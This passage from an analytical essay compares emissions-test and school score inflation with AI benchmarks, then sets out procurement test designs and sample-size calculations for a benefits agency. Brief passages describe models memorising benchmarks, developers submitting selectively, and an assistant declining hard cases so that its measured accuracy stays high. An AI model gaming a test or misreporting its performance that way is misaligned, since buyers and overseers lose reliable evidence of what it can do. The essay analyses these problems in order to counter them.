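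The gap is much wider for plug-in hybrids, which in 2023 emitted about five times their official figure, mostly because the official calculation greatly overestimates how often people drive on electricity. The laboratory may measure emissions correctly for each way of driving, but the average will still be wrong if the calculation weights them incorrectly. The benefits agency would make the same mistake if routine renewals made up 90% of its test cases but only half of its actual letters.

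Between 2018 and 2023, the official emissions of new cars, excluding those with no exhaust emissions, fell by 16%, but Díaz and colleagues estimate that the same cars' emissions on the road fell by 1%.

Regulators can use the meters to respond without designing another test. The EU has told the European Commission to assess a mechanism that would adjust each maker's results from 2030 if the gap grows. Under that mechanism, a maker would gain little from reducing emissions only in the laboratory. National authorities must also check the official figures by testing cars already in use, according to the European Commission.

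### How to tell whether pupils learned more

Daniel Koretz, an American education researcher, has studied the same problem in schools since the 1980s. If pupils have improved at mathematics, they should do better on any reasonable mathematics test. Koretz therefore compares their gains on the official exam with their gains on another test of the same subject that nobody has much reason to prepare them for. A much larger gain on the official exam suggests score inflation, a rise in scores that doesn't reflect more learning.

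One large, poor urban district changed its official test, which made the comparison especially clear. Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) call the old test C and the new one B in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*. Both were commercial multiple-choice tests, and the district published every school's results. The table gives the median school's mathematics score for third-graders (about eight or nine years old). A score of 3.7 was the national average at that time of year, and each tenth of a point represents about a month of schooling.

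| Year | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | C, in its last year as the official test | 4.25 |
| 1987 | B, in its first year as the official test | 3.7 |
| 1990 | B, still the official test | 4.3 |
| 1990 | C, given again by the researchers | 3.83 |

When the district changed tests, scores fell by about half a school year and then recovered, with much of the recovery coming in a single year. However, when Koretz and colleagues gave the old test to 840 pupils in 36 schools in 1990, the median school scored about four months lower than in 1986. The pupils tested in the two years were different children, so teaching had probably shifted from the old test to the new one. After the researchers adjusted for the tests' different national averages, scores on the old test were about six months below those on the new one. In the worst school, the difference was more than three years.

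Lack of effort on a test that didn't count is an unlikely explanation. A few weeks after the official test, the researchers gave some pupils a parallel form of B, with different questions in the same style, and the scores were within one month of the official ones. The schools' ethnic make-up hadn't changed much on average either.

The researchers also wrote a test that covered the same content as B but included open-ended questions. They corrected for its greater difficulty using results from pupils in two other districts. Even after this correction, pupils scored seven months lower on this test than on B in mathematics, and three months lower in reading.

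Reading scores followed a less clear pattern. The median school's score fell from 3.8 to 3.0 when the district switched to test B, and had gained only one month by 1990. Schools apparently don't always learn to raise the score on a new test, even when the results are public.

*Source of Lake Wobegon* argues that the study by Koretz and colleagues is hard to check because it names neither the district nor the tests. The researchers had promised confidentiality because districts saw the research as politically risky. One of their main sites withdrew weeks before testing was due to begin.

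### Kentucky and the national record

In the 1990s, Kentucky gave cash to schools that improved on its state exam and sanctioned others, as Education Week (1998) described. Fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on this exam between 1992 and 1994 but fell slightly on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test that samples pupils and has few consequences for schools. Koretz told Education Week (2008) that the state gains were "bogus".

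In a survey by Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996), *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, Kentucky educators credited the first gains in their schools to test preparation and familiarity much more than to better knowledge or skills. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reported that the state's fourth-graders had improved on the federal reading test between 1994 and 1998, although researchers had disputed whether the exclusion of some disabled pupils explained the rise. Scores can therefore rise faster than learning at first, and some real learning can still follow.

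Kentucky was one of the most serious cases, and typical gaps are smaller. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) uses results from 2009 to 2024 to estimate that state exam scores rise about 0.05 standard deviations more than federal scores every two years, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to the 52nd percentile. Some of the difference may arise because the exams cover different material. States that improve most on one kind of test also tend to improve most on the other (the correlation is between 0.74 and 0.83), so inflated scores can still contain useful information.

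Officials can also weaken a requirement without anyone inflating a score. By the end of the 1970s, at least 29 American states had minimum competency tests, which pupils typically had to pass to graduate. *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* (Ho and Polikoff, 2025) reports that the pass marks were low and pupils had many chances to retake the exam, so the tests were much milder in practice than the laws suggested.

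Replacing an exam helps only until schools get used to the new one. Koretz explained in Education Week (2008) that teachers can inflate scores only if the next exam is somewhat predictable in its content, format, style or scoring. He later led a project on "self-monitoring" exams, which include audit questions in the official test (Institute of Education Sciences, *Developing More Effective Test-Based Accountability by Improving Validity Under High-Stakes Conditions*, 2011). Officials could use these questions to check for inflation every year without running a second exam.

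### Which lessons apply to AI?

Banning cheating would probably leave much of the distortion in AI scores, as it would have with cars. Developers can legally choose the harness, effort setting and practice material that suit a benchmark. When they run the test themselves, they are in much the same position as a car maker that supplied the resistance settings for the test rollers. A new model also gives a developer another chance to fit the test, as a redesign did for car makers, so a small gap between last year's assistant's score and its real-world performance is weak evidence that its successor's gap will be small.

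Ho and Polikoff argue that evidence collected when little depends on a school test can't support using the test for accountability. For the same reason, evidence that a benchmark works well in research isn't enough to justify making it a release or procurement requirement.

Fresh questions in the same style, like those in GSM1k, might not reveal the problem either. The district's pupils did equally well on the parallel form of B but much worse on other mathematics tests. The benefits agency could learn more by also asking models for the same facts in another form, such as a reply to a claimant's question. It would need to allow for any difference in difficulty between the two forms, perhaps by giving both to older models released before the benchmark existed.

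AI scores can become far more misleading than fuel figures. Engineers can tune a car for the driving cycle, but an ordinary car still has to burn fuel to complete it, and the average gap between test and road figures across Europe peaked at about 40%. A language model can memorise a whole test and fail nearly every question once someone rewords it, as the small models did with MATH. This can also happen by accident, as it did when Soofi S learned GPQA questions, while Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that recognised the test.

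AI benchmarks are also replaced much more often. Europe kept its old driving cycle for decades, while OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro for only five months. Frequent replacement gives developers less time to tune their models to each test, but it also prevents anyone from tracking the gap on one test for 16 years. The district's pupils did no better on the old test in 1990 than in 1986, so their recovery on the new one was fairly clearly inflated. It is much harder to separate preparation from progress when an AI score rises, because AI models really are improving quickly.

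Measuring performance in use is harder for AI than for cars, because a fuel meter works automatically, while someone who knows the benefit rules has to decide whether a letter is correct. But audits before purchase are much easier. Koretz and his colleagues had to find a willing district and test hundreds of children, while the agency could run an old test, a new one and a differently worded one on the same assistant in an afternoon.

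## Do secret or regularly replaced tests solve the problem?

The benefits agency could keep its 500 cases secret so that no supplier can train on them, replace the cases every few months, or limit how often a supplier may take the test. Each measure blocks some ways of getting a falsely high score but not others.

In a sequestered test, a third party keeps the questions from developers and runs the test itself. As long as the questions stay secret, developers can't train on them, even by accident. But if the evaluator sends the questions to the developer's servers, the developer could record them, just as developers collect prompts from Chatbot Arena. To prevent this, the evaluator has to run the model on computers that the developer can't monitor.

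### NIST's secret tests

NIST launched a programme of sequestered tests, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. As NIST (2026) describes it, data providers contribute a dataset that nobody else can access and a task to perform on it, while model providers submit models. Participation is voluntary, and NIST scores every model on the same data with the same metrics. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists the first three tests, all of which involve analysing images:

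| Subject | Trials | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that can hold single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Variants in the human genome | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Public safety events | 3,000 | Detection cost function, which penalises missed events and false alarms |

At launch, NIST had results from only one model, listed as "Example Model 1", and scheduled the evaluation period to begin in August. The launch results therefore can't show whether secret tests rank models differently from public ones.

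The design does address selective submission. NIST plans to post the results of all submitted systems and name the organisations behind them, so a developer that submitted 27 versions would have all 27 results published. The developer could still compare its versions on a similar test of its own and submit only the best one.

Publishing exact scores still allows some test-set overfitting, though less on a large test. The genome test has 10,000 trials, the minimum Roelofs and colleagues suggested after studying Kaggle contests, but the quantum dot test is much smaller.

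Keeping a test secret doesn't make it resemble the buyer's work. On the website for its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* programme, NIST warns against expecting results on its tasks to carry over to new data and tasks. It hopes that some generalisation will become possible once it has many more tests, and it plans to have hundreds in the long term. An agency with its own confidential cases could apply to become a data provider, but NIST will at first favour datasets that are easy to add and likely to have a large impact.

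### Who owned the FrontierMath problems?

Hard questions are expensive to write, and AI developers are among the few organisations willing to pay for them. Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult original mathematics problems, in November 2024. The next month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI disclosed OpenAI's support for the benchmark only around the time of that announcement. A post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, set off a public dispute in January 2025.

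Epoch AI then published the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the problems and their solutions, but for a planned holdout of 50 it would receive only the questions. Epoch AI could test any company's model, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It had also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. Most of the contributing mathematicians had believed that only Epoch AI would use their work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

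In a reply to the LessWrong post, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. OpenAI also said that it had not used them to guide the development of o3. Both statements may well be true, but outsiders couldn't check them. A company that keeps its promise not to train on a test can still use the test to choose between versions of a model, which is enough to cause overfitting.

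The holdout was meant to allow an independent check, but bruce, in *bruce's Shortform*, pointed out on the Effective Altruism Forum that it did not exist yet. Even once complete, 50 problems can reveal only a large advantage. Suppose a model solves about 25% of problems, and Epoch AI compares its score on the 250 known problems with its score on the 50 in the holdout. The standard error of the difference is:

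√(0.25 × 0.75 / 250 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 50) = 6.7 percentage points

The 95% margin is therefore about 13 points, so a leak that raised the score from 20% to 30% could easily go unnoticed.

OpenAI had access to FrontierMath problems that were kept secret from the public and its competitors. Such a benchmark can be worse than a public one for comparing companies, because only one company has the chance to prepare. NIST is not funded by a developer, but a similar conflict could arise in AITE if a company supplied both a dataset and a model for the same test.

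### Questions newer than the model

An evaluator can also use questions that did not exist when the developer collected its training data. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collects programming puzzles from three contest websites and records the date of each contest. It tests a model only on puzzles published after the model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends, or after its release date if the developer hasn't published a cutoff.

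Comparing a model's scores on older and newer puzzles can reveal contamination. A 33-billion-parameter base model from the Chinese company DeepSeek solved about 60% of the May 2023 puzzles from the website LeetCode, but almost none from September 2023, the month of the model's release. Codestral, a coding model from the French company Mistral, solved 36.5% of the puzzles published up to January 2024 and 28.3% of later ones. GPT-4o's score on LeetCode puzzles also dropped around its official training-data cutoff.

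Such drops would also occur if the newer puzzles were harder. To keep the difficulty balanced, Jain and colleagues use the contest websites' own ratings, leave out the hardest puzzles and sort the rest into three levels. The mix hardly changed over the first year:

| Period | Puzzles | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 to May 2024 | 511 | 36% | 40% | 24% |
| September 2023 to May 2024 | 349 | 36% | 39% | 25% |

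Difficulty ratings are rather coarse, so models that could not have seen any of the puzzles are a better check. The tested version of GPT-4 Turbo had a cutoff of April 2023, before the first puzzle appeared. If later puzzles had been harder, its score should have fallen too, but it did not change drastically from month to month. DeepSeek's drop also occurred mainly on LeetCode puzzles, while its scores on another site's puzzles stayed fairly stable, which suggests that its training data included LeetCode material.

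Small leaks are harder to detect this way. LeetCode supplied 235 puzzles over 13 months, or about 18 a month. For a model that solves half of them, the standard error of a monthly score is about 12 points. DeepSeek's large drop is obvious despite this noise, but a drop as small as Codestral's shows up only when the evaluator combines many months of results.

A test made of recent questions stops being new once developers train their next models. An AI agent with internet access might also find published solutions during the test. New questions don't stop developers from practicing on old contest puzzles or submitting selectively, as happened on the Arena despite its constantly changing prompts.

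LiveCodeBench gets its questions with little extra work because contest organisers write them anyway and thousands of contestants help find mistakes. The benefits agency also receives new cases every week, but its caseworkers would have to work out the correct facts for each letter.

### Limits on reuse

Medical device makers have a similar problem, because scans with a confirmed diagnosis are hard to collect. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses it in FDA's *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* (2022), guidance on software that marks possible abnormalities, such as lung nodules, on medical images. The recommendations aren't binding. The FDA encourages companies to test each new or modified algorithm on newly acquired cases, and asks those that reuse cases to show that this doesn't bias the results unreasonably. It recommends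 that they:

- draw the test cases at random from a larger database that keeps growing;
- retire cases from outdated equipment or procedures;
- use each case only a small, fixed number of times;
- give the algorithm's developers nothing but summary results;
- log who used the data, under what conditions and with what results.

Random draws reduce overlap between tests. If a company has 5,000 cases and draws 500 for each test, two tests will share about 50 cases on average. The log makes selective submission harder to hide, because it should include tests whose results the company never reported to the FDA. But the company keeps the log, so the log offers less protection than a test run by a third party.

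The FDA also wants separate results for reused and new cases. Suppose the agency reuses 400 old cases and adds 100 new ones, and an assistant gets 96% of the old cases right but 90% of the new ones. The gap is about 1.9 standard errors, which would justify a closer look but wouldn't prove that the supplier had tuned its assistant to the old cases.

In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022), Feng, Pennello and colleagues at the FDA and the University of California, San Francisco simulated what can go wrong without such limits. They started with the best possible model for their simulated data, so every change made it worse. A simulated developer proposed 50 changes and tested them all on the same 100 cases, learning after each test only whether the change had passed. When a change passed, the developer changed the model further in the same direction.

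With an ordinary statistical test with a 10% error rate for each change, the developer got at least one harmful change approved in 75% of Feng and colleagues' simulations. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. By the end, the approved changes appeared to have raised the AUC by at least 0.02, but the true AUC had fallen by 0.025 on average.

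Hiding the exact scores was therefore not enough, because this developer kept going after each approval and every pass or fail decision could influence its next change. A supplier that stops at its first pass learns little, since all its earlier results were failures. Over 15 rounds, the possible sequences of decisions lead to 32,767 (2¹⁵ − 1) different tests. The simplest correction divides the 10% error allowance equally among them, so a change passes only if a result that good would occur by chance at most about 3 times in a million. This prevents most false approvals but also rejects many real improvements.

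Feng and colleagues developed less wasteful corrections. When a change passes, their methods transfer its share of the error allowance to later tests, and they also account for how similar the models are. In a second simulation, with 800 test cases and mostly beneficial changes, an average of 2 of up to 15 changes passed under the simplest correction and 5.5 under the best new method. The final models had AUCs of about 0.75 and 0.80, respectively. But the best method requires developers to specify in advance how they would normally update the model.

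Reusing a test set doesn't always do this much damage. Mania and colleagues note that a new test set revealed no overfitting on MNIST, even though researchers had used its images of handwritten digits for years. The simulated developer had a far smaller test set and was deliberately trying to overfit.

Ideally, every new version would face new cases, as Gossmann, Sahiner and Pezeshk (2018), in *Test data reuse for evaluation of adaptive machine learning algorithms*, recommend. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives the total number of cases needed to test T versions this way:

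n ≥ T · ln(2T / δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the permitted margin and δ is the chance that at least one score is off by more than that. To test ten versions with a margin of 5 points and 95% confidence, the agency would need about 12,000 cases, or 1,200 for each version. If a caseworker needed 20 minutes to prepare the correct answer for each case, preparing them all would take 4,000 hours. The formula is conservative, so the agency might need fewer cases, but the total still grows slightly faster than the number of versions.

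### Do secret tests wear out just as fast?

A study presented at ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference, appears to weaken the case for secrecy. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) examined 60 text benchmarks and found nearly half saturated. Private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, and Akhtar and colleagues conclude that benchmark creators should not rely on hidden test sets alone as a long-term defence.

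They calculate saturation from the gap between the best model's score, s₁, and the fifth-best model's score, s₅:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

SE is the standard error of the gap. S is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise, and close to 0 when it is large. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when S is at least 0.7, as it was for 29 of the 60 benchmarks. Regularly adding new questions did not keep the top models' scores far apart on LiveCodeBench or LiveBench. LiveCodeBench had an S of 0.77, with 3.9 points between the top five models, and LiveBench had an S of 0.99, with a gap of 1.1 points.

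But the comparison of public and private benchmarks included only four private ones. If saturation were unrelated to secrecy, there would still be about a 6% chance that none of the four would be among the 29 saturated benchmarks, so even that result, the best possible for secrecy, would have missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Akhtar and colleagues also compared values of S, which give somewhat more information than counts, but four benchmarks are too few to rule out a substantial benefit. They compared saturation at one point in time, between groups of similar age, and did not measure how quickly each benchmark had saturated.

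The share of benchmarks that count as saturated also depends on an unusual choice in the formula. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error from the square root of the number of questions. The 1,000 questions they list for LiveCodeBench therefore count as about 32, which gives a standard error of 7.6 points. With all 1,000 questions, it would be about 1.35 points, and S would fall from 0.77 to almost zero. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions for every benchmark, the order from most to least saturated stayed similar, with a correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks remained in the same saturation category. Public and private benchmarks might still look similar under a different formula, but the share that counts as saturated would probably no longer be "nearly half".

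Even a perfect measure of saturation would not measure contamination. Suppose five models would each score 80% on an uncontaminated test of 1,000 questions. Because their scores are identical, the saturation measure S is 1. If one of them has memorised enough answers to score 95%, the gap widens to 15 points and S falls to about 0.03, so the leak makes the benchmark look less saturated.

A secret test can also saturate because models have learned to do the task. If the best assistants all get 99% of the agency's hidden cases right, the test can no longer rank them, but the agency can choose the cheapest. Akhtar and colleagues likewise say that when scores on a valid benchmark converge near the maximum, they can reflect real mastery. A high score on a secret test is better evidence of mastery than the same score on a public one, because models are less likely to have memorised the answers.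 Public and private benchmarks could therefore saturate equally fast for partly different reasons.

A high S doesn't always mean that models have mastered the test, though. LiveBench's top models were stuck at around 79%, perhaps because they had similar weaknesses or because some of the questions were faulty. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't identify what causes saturation.

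The study does give buyers a reason to plan to replace even a secret test. It found that 54.5% of benchmarks over five years old were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those under two, although this trend was not statistically significant. Benchmarks written by experts resisted saturation better than others of similar age. Larger ones did too, partly because the formula gives a lower S when more questions reduce the standard error.

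### Mistakes that nobody can see

Keeping questions secret also hides their mistakes, because outsiders can usually find errors in an answer key only if they can read it. Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems, such as wrong answers, ambiguous questions or signs of contamination, in 40 of the 60 benchmarks they examined. OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench found many unfair tasks even though programmers had been able to inspect the benchmark for years, so a secret benchmark that few people have checked could easily be worse.

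Suppose 25 of the agency's 500 secret cases are marked against a wrong answer. A perfect assistant would score 95% and barely pass, while one that made a single mistake on the other 475 would fail. The rejected supplier couldn't point out the faulty cases because it would never have seen them.

The agency could instead retire a random 100 cases each quarter, publish them with their answer keys and add new ones. If outsiders found 5 faulty cases among those 100, the error rate in the cases still in use would probably be between 2% and 11%, so the agency would know to check those cases. Suppliers could practise on the retired cases, but that would do little harm if the cases resembled the agency's real work. Akhtar and colleagues also recommend regular updates and rotating hidden subsets.

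The table compares the methods by which routes to a falsely high score they close.

| Method | Training on the test questions | Tuning to one test set | Publishing only the best version | Practice on similar questions | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, fixed test | Open | Open | Open | Open | Low cost, and anyone can check the questions |
| Sequestered test | Closed while the questions stay secret | Slower, especially on a large test | Closed if the evaluator publishes every result | Open | A trusted evaluator, and mistakes that outsiders can't see |
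| Dated or refreshed test | Closed until developers train on the new questions | Mostly closed for each new batch | Open | Open | A steady supply of equally difficult questions |
| FDA-style limits on reuse | Closed if the firewall holds | Reduced | Visible in an honest log | Open | A large, growing pool of cases and strict record-keeping |
| Pass or fail only, with corrected pass marks | Closed only if the questions are secret | Closed for the planned number of attempts | Closed if every attempt counts | Open | Some real improvements fail |
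| New cases for every version | Closed if the cases stay secret until the test | Closed | Closed if the evaluator counts every version | Open | About 12,000 cases for ten versions in the example above |

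## How can a requirement be written so that a known test set cannot satisfy it?

The benefits agency could write its accuracy requirement in either of these ways:

> Clause A: The assistant must score at least 90% on a named public benchmark.

> Clause B: This requirement covers every letter the agency sends about a new award, a changed payment or a repayment. The agency draws 124 cases at random from those that arrive after the supplier has fixed the version it will deliver. The assistant drafts one letter per case, using the same settings as in daily use. It passes if no more than two letters omit or misstate a required fact. A pass shows with 95% confidence that at least 95% of its letters are correct. The supplier has one attempt. The agency repeats the test after any change to the assistant or the benefit rules, and at least once a year.

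Under Clause A, a supplier can train on leaked questions, try 27 versions or choose a harness that raises its score, and the agency has no grounds to complain. The benchmark might also contain no benefits letters.

Under Clause B, the supplier must commit to a version before the test cases exist. The program that stored the 500 old letters would fail, and the contaminated assistant that gets 12% of new letters wrong would have about a 1 in 48,000 chance of making at most two errors. The supplier can still practise on benefits letters as much as it likes, but this will help only if its assistant learns to write better ones.

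### How many cases does the agency need?

Reliability engineers solve the same problem when they decide how many parts to test. In HBK's *cumulative binomial for test design and analysis*, the engineer chooses a required reliability, a confidence level and a maximum number of failures, then solves for the number of units. For letters, let R be the required accuracy, n the number of cases and c the number of errors allowed. An assistant with an accuracy of exactly R passes with probability:

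P(pass) = Σ C(n, i) · (1 − R)^i · R^(n−i), summed over i = 0 to c

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n letters are wrong. For 95% confidence, the agency needs the smallest n that brings this probability down to 5% or less. If it allows no errors, the sum is just Rⁿ. Since 0.95⁵⁸ is 0.051 and 0.95⁵⁹ is 0.048, it needs 59 cases. Allowing one error takes 93 cases, and allowing two takes 124. The table adds a larger test and shows how often better assistants would pass:

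| Cases | Errors allowed | Passes if 95% accurate | Passes if 98% accurate | Passes if 99% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 4.8% | 30% | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 5.0% | 44% | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | 5.0% | 55% | 87% |
| 500 | 16 | 3.4% | 97% | over 99.9% |

The 59-case test takes the least work to prepare, but an assistant that gets 99% of letters right would fail it almost half the time. Larger samples keep the same standard but reject fewer good assistants. At 20 minutes a case, preparing the correct answers for the four tests takes about 20, 31, 41 and 167 hours.

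The agency's original limit of 25 errors in 500 was much weaker, since an assistant with exactly 95% accuracy would pass more than half the time.

The 95% confidence level describes the test, not any particular assistant. ReliaWiki's *Non-Parametric Binomial Test Design Example* explains it as a limit on how often a substandard product passes. If 20 suppliers took the test with assistants just under 95% accurate, we would expect about one to pass.

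The number of test cases needed rises quickly with the reliability required. According to Process Excellence Network, showing 99% reliability with 95% confidence takes 299 cases without a failure. For 99.9%, the documentation for the Python package `reliability` gives 2,995. To show with the same confidence that fewer than 1 letter in 1,000 wrongly demands money from a claimant, the agency would need about 1,000 hours of caseworkers' time and no such letter in the sample. For errors this rare, it makes more sense to check repayment letters before they go out.

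Clause B also has the same weakness as China's 90% pass mark, which is that it averages over every kind of case. If 2% of letters go to bereaved families, an assistant that gets all of those wrong and everything else right is 98% accurate and would pass the 500-case test 97% of the time. The agency therefore needs a separate sample, with its own pass rule, for each group it isn't willing to fail.

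### Why a second attempt needs new cases and a stricter rule

Every new attempt needs a new random sample. Otherwise, a supplier that made three errors on the 124 cases and learned which letters were wrong could pass a retake by correcting only one of them.

An assistant can still pass a new sample by luck. Over ten attempts, an assistant just under 95% accurate has about a 40% chance of passing at least once. To keep that chance at 5%, the agency can divide the 5% among the attempts. If it allows five attempts, each gets 1%, and an assistant must get 90 cases in a row right instead of 59.

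The agency can also set no limit on attempts if it halves the allowance each time, to 2.5%, 1.25%, 0.625% and so on, which never total more than 5%. With no errors allowed, the first attempt takes 72 cases, the second 86, the third 99 and the fourth 113. Each further attempt adds only 13 or 14 cases, so a supplier that really has improved its assistant isn't shut out.

The agency also has to decide what counts as an attempt. If five resellers offer the same model with almost the same instructions, one of them may pass by luck even though none is good enough. Suppliers should therefore disclose which model they use and every earlier result on the agency's tests, including results under another company's name.

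### Terms that keep the test honest

Chatbot Arena's users voted on one version of Llama 4 Maverick while Meta released another, so the contract has to require that the version delivered is the version tested. The model's name isn't specific enough, because two hosts can run the same model with noticeably different abilities, for example if one compresses it to save money. *A Minimum Viable Evidence Package for Public-Sector AI Procurement*, from TAIRC, a group that studies AI evaluation and documentation, recommends recording the hosting arrangement, the system's instructions, the tools and data sources connected to it, and any intermediary company that can alter the output.

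A fixed harness prevents a supplier from raising its score by changing how it runs the test. tianpan.co's *The Model Card Benchmark Whose Methodology Shifted* describes a hypothetical contract that requires 84% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The provider reports 87% for its new model, but the customer's own tests show a 2% decline. The provider had changed its method, perhaps by taking the best of three answers, and disclosed this in a footnote. The blog suggests specifying the benchmark's version, the prompt format and the number of tries in the contract. That would fix Clause A's wording, but the contract would still require a score on someone else's problems. The blog prefers a contract based on the customer's own tasks.

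NIST published a draft guide to running benchmarks, AI 800-2, in January 2026. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes voluntary practices for three stages: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and reporting the results. Clause A skips most of the first stage because it starts from a benchmark, which may not fit the agency's objective. The draft also advises evaluators to qualify their claims and consider publishing results for individual questions. These practices make a score easier to interpret, but a supplier could follow them all and accurately report a contaminated result. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) asked NIST to address tests used for certification, since insurers and regulators increasingly rely on them.

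The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) builds on the NIST draft with more detailed advice for outside evaluators. The network, which has ten members including the United States and the European Union, recommends splitting test data into three separate parts:

- two to five cases for first experiments;
- 70% to 80% of the cases for adjusting prompts and settings;
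- 20% to 30% for the final result, which nobody looks at before then.

If the agency applied this to its 500 old cases, it would have 100 to 150 left for the final test, enough for the 93-case version and possibly the 124-case one. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb. It also tells evaluators to agree on the method before the test begins and to record the model version, the host, the exact test code and every setting they tried or discarded. A losing supplier could use that record to check whether the agency treated all suppliers alike.

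Ganhotra proposes a similar record for public leaderboards, under the slogan "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would travel with the score and show:

- how people reviewed the benchmark and which tasks they removed;
- which unstated details the tests require, such as the name of a function;
- what the benchmark's creators did to limit leaks;
- how uncertain the score is;
- a second score on the cleanest tasks, if some are cleaner than others.

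He wants the same disclosures for companies' internal benchmarks. For SWE-bench Verified, buyers would have learned more from a second score on the 418 tasks in which OpenAI found no flaws than they did from the headline figure.

Disclosure alone may not change much. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 announcement still printed the model's SWE-Bench Pro score, with an asterisk about evidence of memorisation. If a contract specifies only a score, the buyer can be obliged to accept the product even when the audit trail reveals a problem. The contract therefore has to specify what happens in that case, for instance that only the score on the clean tasks counts.

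Updates can make a test result obsolete. TAIRC recommends defining in advance which changes count as material, and its list includes a new model, revised instructions, a new safety filter and a new data source. US federal guidance on buying AI encourages agencies to require notice of new features and the option to return to an earlier version. That option is little use if the developer has switched off the old model, so the agency should also require the supplier to keep it available until the new one passes testing.

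Finally, the agency can tie part of the payment to results in use. If staff check ten randomly chosen letters a week, they will have checked 500 in just under a year. At 98% accuracy, they would find about one error every five weeks. If an unannounced update cut accuracy to 88%, they would find about six in the same period. The contract would also need to count letters that the assistant declines to write, or the supplier could protect its payments by handing every difficult case back to staff.

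### When only part of the work is measured

Clause B counts wrong facts, so the supplier gains nothing under it by making a letter clearer. A letter can contain every required fact and still confuse a grieving widow. As more money depends on the error count, the supplier has more reason to move its engineers from work on clarity to work on accuracy.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out how strong a reward should be in this situation. They used the American debate over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores as an example. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication to concentrate on the basic skills in the exam. Some teachers cheated. In 1989, a geography teacher in South Carolina was caught giving pupils answers to a state test to improve her own performance rating.

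In a simplified version of their model, the supplier puts effort t₁ into accuracy and t₂ into clarity. The agency measures only accuracy, with random noise of variance σ², and pays a fixed fee plus α for each unit of measured accuracy. A little more accuracy is worth B₁ to the agency, and a little more clarity is worth B₂. The parameter r measures how much the supplier dislikes risk, and k, between 0 and 1, measures how much the two tasks compete for the same staff.

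The supplier works on accuracy until a little more would cost it exactly α. It gets no reward for clarity, so it provides only as much as it is willing to give for nothing. (Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people do some work well without extra pay.) If the cost of each task rises at a standard rate of 1, raising α by one unit has two effects:

change in accuracy = 1 / (1 − k²)

change in clarity = −k / (1 − k²)

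Every unit of accuracy gained therefore costs k units of clarity. The best reward is the one that maximises the total benefit to both sides, after subtracting the supplier's effort and the cost of the risk it bears:

α = (B₁ − kB₂) / [1 + rσ²(1 − k²)]

Suppose accuracy and clarity are equally valuable, with B₁ = B₂ = 1, and the measurement has no noise. If the tasks don't compete, α is 1, and the supplier receives the full value of each improvement. If k is 0.5, α falls to 0.5. If k is 0.5 and clarity is twice as valuable as accuracy, α is zero, even though the agency can measure accuracy perfectly. Noise also weakens the reward. With equal values, k at 0.5 and rσ² at 1, α is about 0.29.

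Holmstrom and Milgrom use a more extreme case to explain why householders rarely pay builders a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. The householder can measure the finishing date but not courtesy or attention to detail. If the unmeasured work is essential and both kinds of work draw on the same effort, the best contract pays a fixed sum. Commercial buyers do include bonuses for finishing on time, which the economists attribute to the buyers' greater ability to specify and check quality.

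The agency can't use the formula to set a pass mark, because the formula assumes that every improvement earns the same reward. A gate rewards improvement strongly just below the pass mark and not at all above it, so suppliers near the line probably divert more effort. But the model does suggest several ways to limit the damage. The agency could measure clarity too, by asking claimants to read the sampled letters and explain what they have to do next. It could keep the performance payment small. It could also rely on restrictions, which Holmstrom and Milgrom describe as substitutes for rewards when performance is hard to measure. A ban on training with test cases or changing the harness makes the undesirable route less attractive without making the score more important.

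In their work on job design, they also recommend giving easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that only the first needs strong incentives. The agency could buy software to calculate the dates and amounts, with a strict accuracy clause in the contract, and pay a fixed fee for a separate tool that turns them into readable letters.

### How much weight should a score carry?

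Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, adapted this model to benchmarks. A designer decides how much weight v to give a test question, and an AI laboratory responds by working to improve its result. Let w be the value to society of improving on the question, x how easily the laboratory can improve, and s the noise in the result. With weight v, the laboratory's expected result rises by xv and its effort costs ½xv². The designer maximises:

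net benefit = wxv − ½xv² − ½rsv²

Setting the derivative to zero gives:

v = w · x / (x + rs)

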